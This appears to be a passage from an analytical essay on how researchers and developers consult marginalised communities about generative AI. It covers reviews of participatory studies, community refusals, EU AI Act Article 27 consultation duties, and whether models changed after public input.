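Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, show that researchers rarely ask affected people about generative AI. Of the 91 empirical papers they reviewed on generative AI and Black communities, nearly all from 2023 to 2025, 14 engaged Black communities directly. Only three of these treated community members as sources of knowledge rather than subjects of study. Only four asked people what they needed from generative AI.

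Most of the other papers evaluated models (52 of the 91) or developed a dataset or benchmark (25). Many reduced Blackness to skin tone or dialect. One study tested financial chatbots with sentences in an exaggerated version of African American English, repeating the kind of stereotype such tests are supposed to detect.

Smith and colleagues also analysed 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports. Of these, 25 blamed harm partly on current policies and institutions, while 55 of the 91 research papers traced it to biased training data. The proposed remedies differed too. Thirteen of the 28 public sources called for regulation, while 78 of the papers recommended improving how developers build AI. (Smith and colleagues write that no paper recommended regulation, but their own table counts five.)

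They conclude that even the 14 papers that engaged people were "participatory in method but not in authority", because someone else controlled the process. That may be slightly too sweeping, since they also say two papers made the community's knowledge part of the research design.

The review covers only computing research, so it would miss work in sociology or media studies. A low share of participatory papers is not always a fault, because a researcher doesn't need a workshop to measure whether a model gives longer prison sentences to speakers of a dialect. The problem is that in most of these papers, Black communities had no part in deciding what was worth measuring.

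### When the answer is no

Some people who are asked how a model should portray them would rather the model did not exist. In *AI Attitudes Among Marginalized Populations in the U.S.*, Haimson and colleagues (2025) found that nonbinary, transgender and disabled people reported more negative attitudes to AI than other people did. A negative attitude doesn't have to mean refusal, since someone can dislike image generators and still want them to draw a wheelchair properly while they exist.

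Few studies make it easy for participants to reject a use of AI. Neither the 80 participatory projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed nor the 2023 survey of transgender and nonbinary people offered that option, but *Particip-AI* asked members of the general public whether developers should go ahead with a use.

Surveys and workshops probably also undercount refusals, because people who want nothing to do with AI are unlikely to spend three hours helping to improve it. Birhane and colleagues count deliberate abstention as a form of participation, but researchers who record only completed questionnaires will miss it. They could ask people who decline an invitation why they declined, and report how many objected to the technology.

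A refusal can cover only some ways of building or using a technology. The Māori speakers refused to hand over their recordings but still wanted speech technology. The US dwarfism organisation ruled out two whole industries but allowed other uses. Specific refusals like these are easier for a developer to follow than a general objection, and a study could invite them by asking which uses, buyers or kinds of data people would rule out.

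One group's refusal also affects people who disagree. If an organisation persuaded a developer to stop depicting disabled people, Jessica Smith would again have no accurate picture of herself. That is a reason to weigh a refusal against other members' wishes, but the question should still be asked.

### Legal duties to consult

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, suggests consulting affected people but doesn't require it. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of those groups where appropriate.

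The duty would also miss most of the harms that communities describe, because it applies to organisations that use high-risk systems. An ordinary image generator is not a high-risk system, even if it portrays disabled people badly. The duty is more relevant to allocative harm, such as when an insurer's system mishandles a transgender customer's records.

The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Under the proposal, the rules would apply from December 2027 at the latest to the uses that Article 27 mainly concerns.

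### Whether released models have changed

The studies described above with transgender and nonbinary people, disabled people and South Asian communities document changes to lists of harms, rubrics, datasets and scorers, but none documents a released model that changed because of what participants said. Thieme and colleagues say researchers still have to show how best to use the Community Libraries to improve models. The filtering test of the Community Scorers left the image generators unchanged.

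At least one model has been trained using public input. Suresh and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic asked a representative sample of about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a model, then used the result to train one. But the participants were the general public, not a group the model had portrayed badly. Suresh and colleagues also found it unclear how any person's contribution affected the model's behaviour.

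There is clearer evidence that models change after public embarrassment than after consultation. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people within days of being ridiculed for its images of Black Nazi soldiers. ChatGPT eventually drew Jessica Smith's arm correctly, after press coverage and reported updates. Her complaint may have helped, but image generators were improving quickly, and a newer model might have drawn her correctly even if she had never complained.

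The same difficulty affects any comparison between an old model and a new one. If blind people criticise how a generator draws Braille devices in 2024 and its successor draws them better in 2026, the developer may have acted on the criticism, or may just have trained a larger model on more pictures. Researchers could test this by looking at communities that nobody consulted. If pictures of their equipment improved just as much, consultation probably made little difference.

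An experiment could give a firmer answer. A developer could train one copy of an image generator on a community's 400 photographs and another on 400 ordinary captioned photographs of people with the same disability. The community lead and other members could then rate pictures from both copies and the original without knowing which model made each picture. If both copies improved equally, the benefit came from having more pictures of disabled people. If the first improved more, the extra improvement came from the community's choice of photographs and its explanations.

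Researchers have already done part of this for the scorers. They compared the same model before and after training on a lead's ratings, so general progress in AI can't explain its improved agreement with the lead. But a scorer only judges pictures, so to show that consultation changed what the public sees, a developer would also have to release the improved generator and publish which changes came from the community's work.
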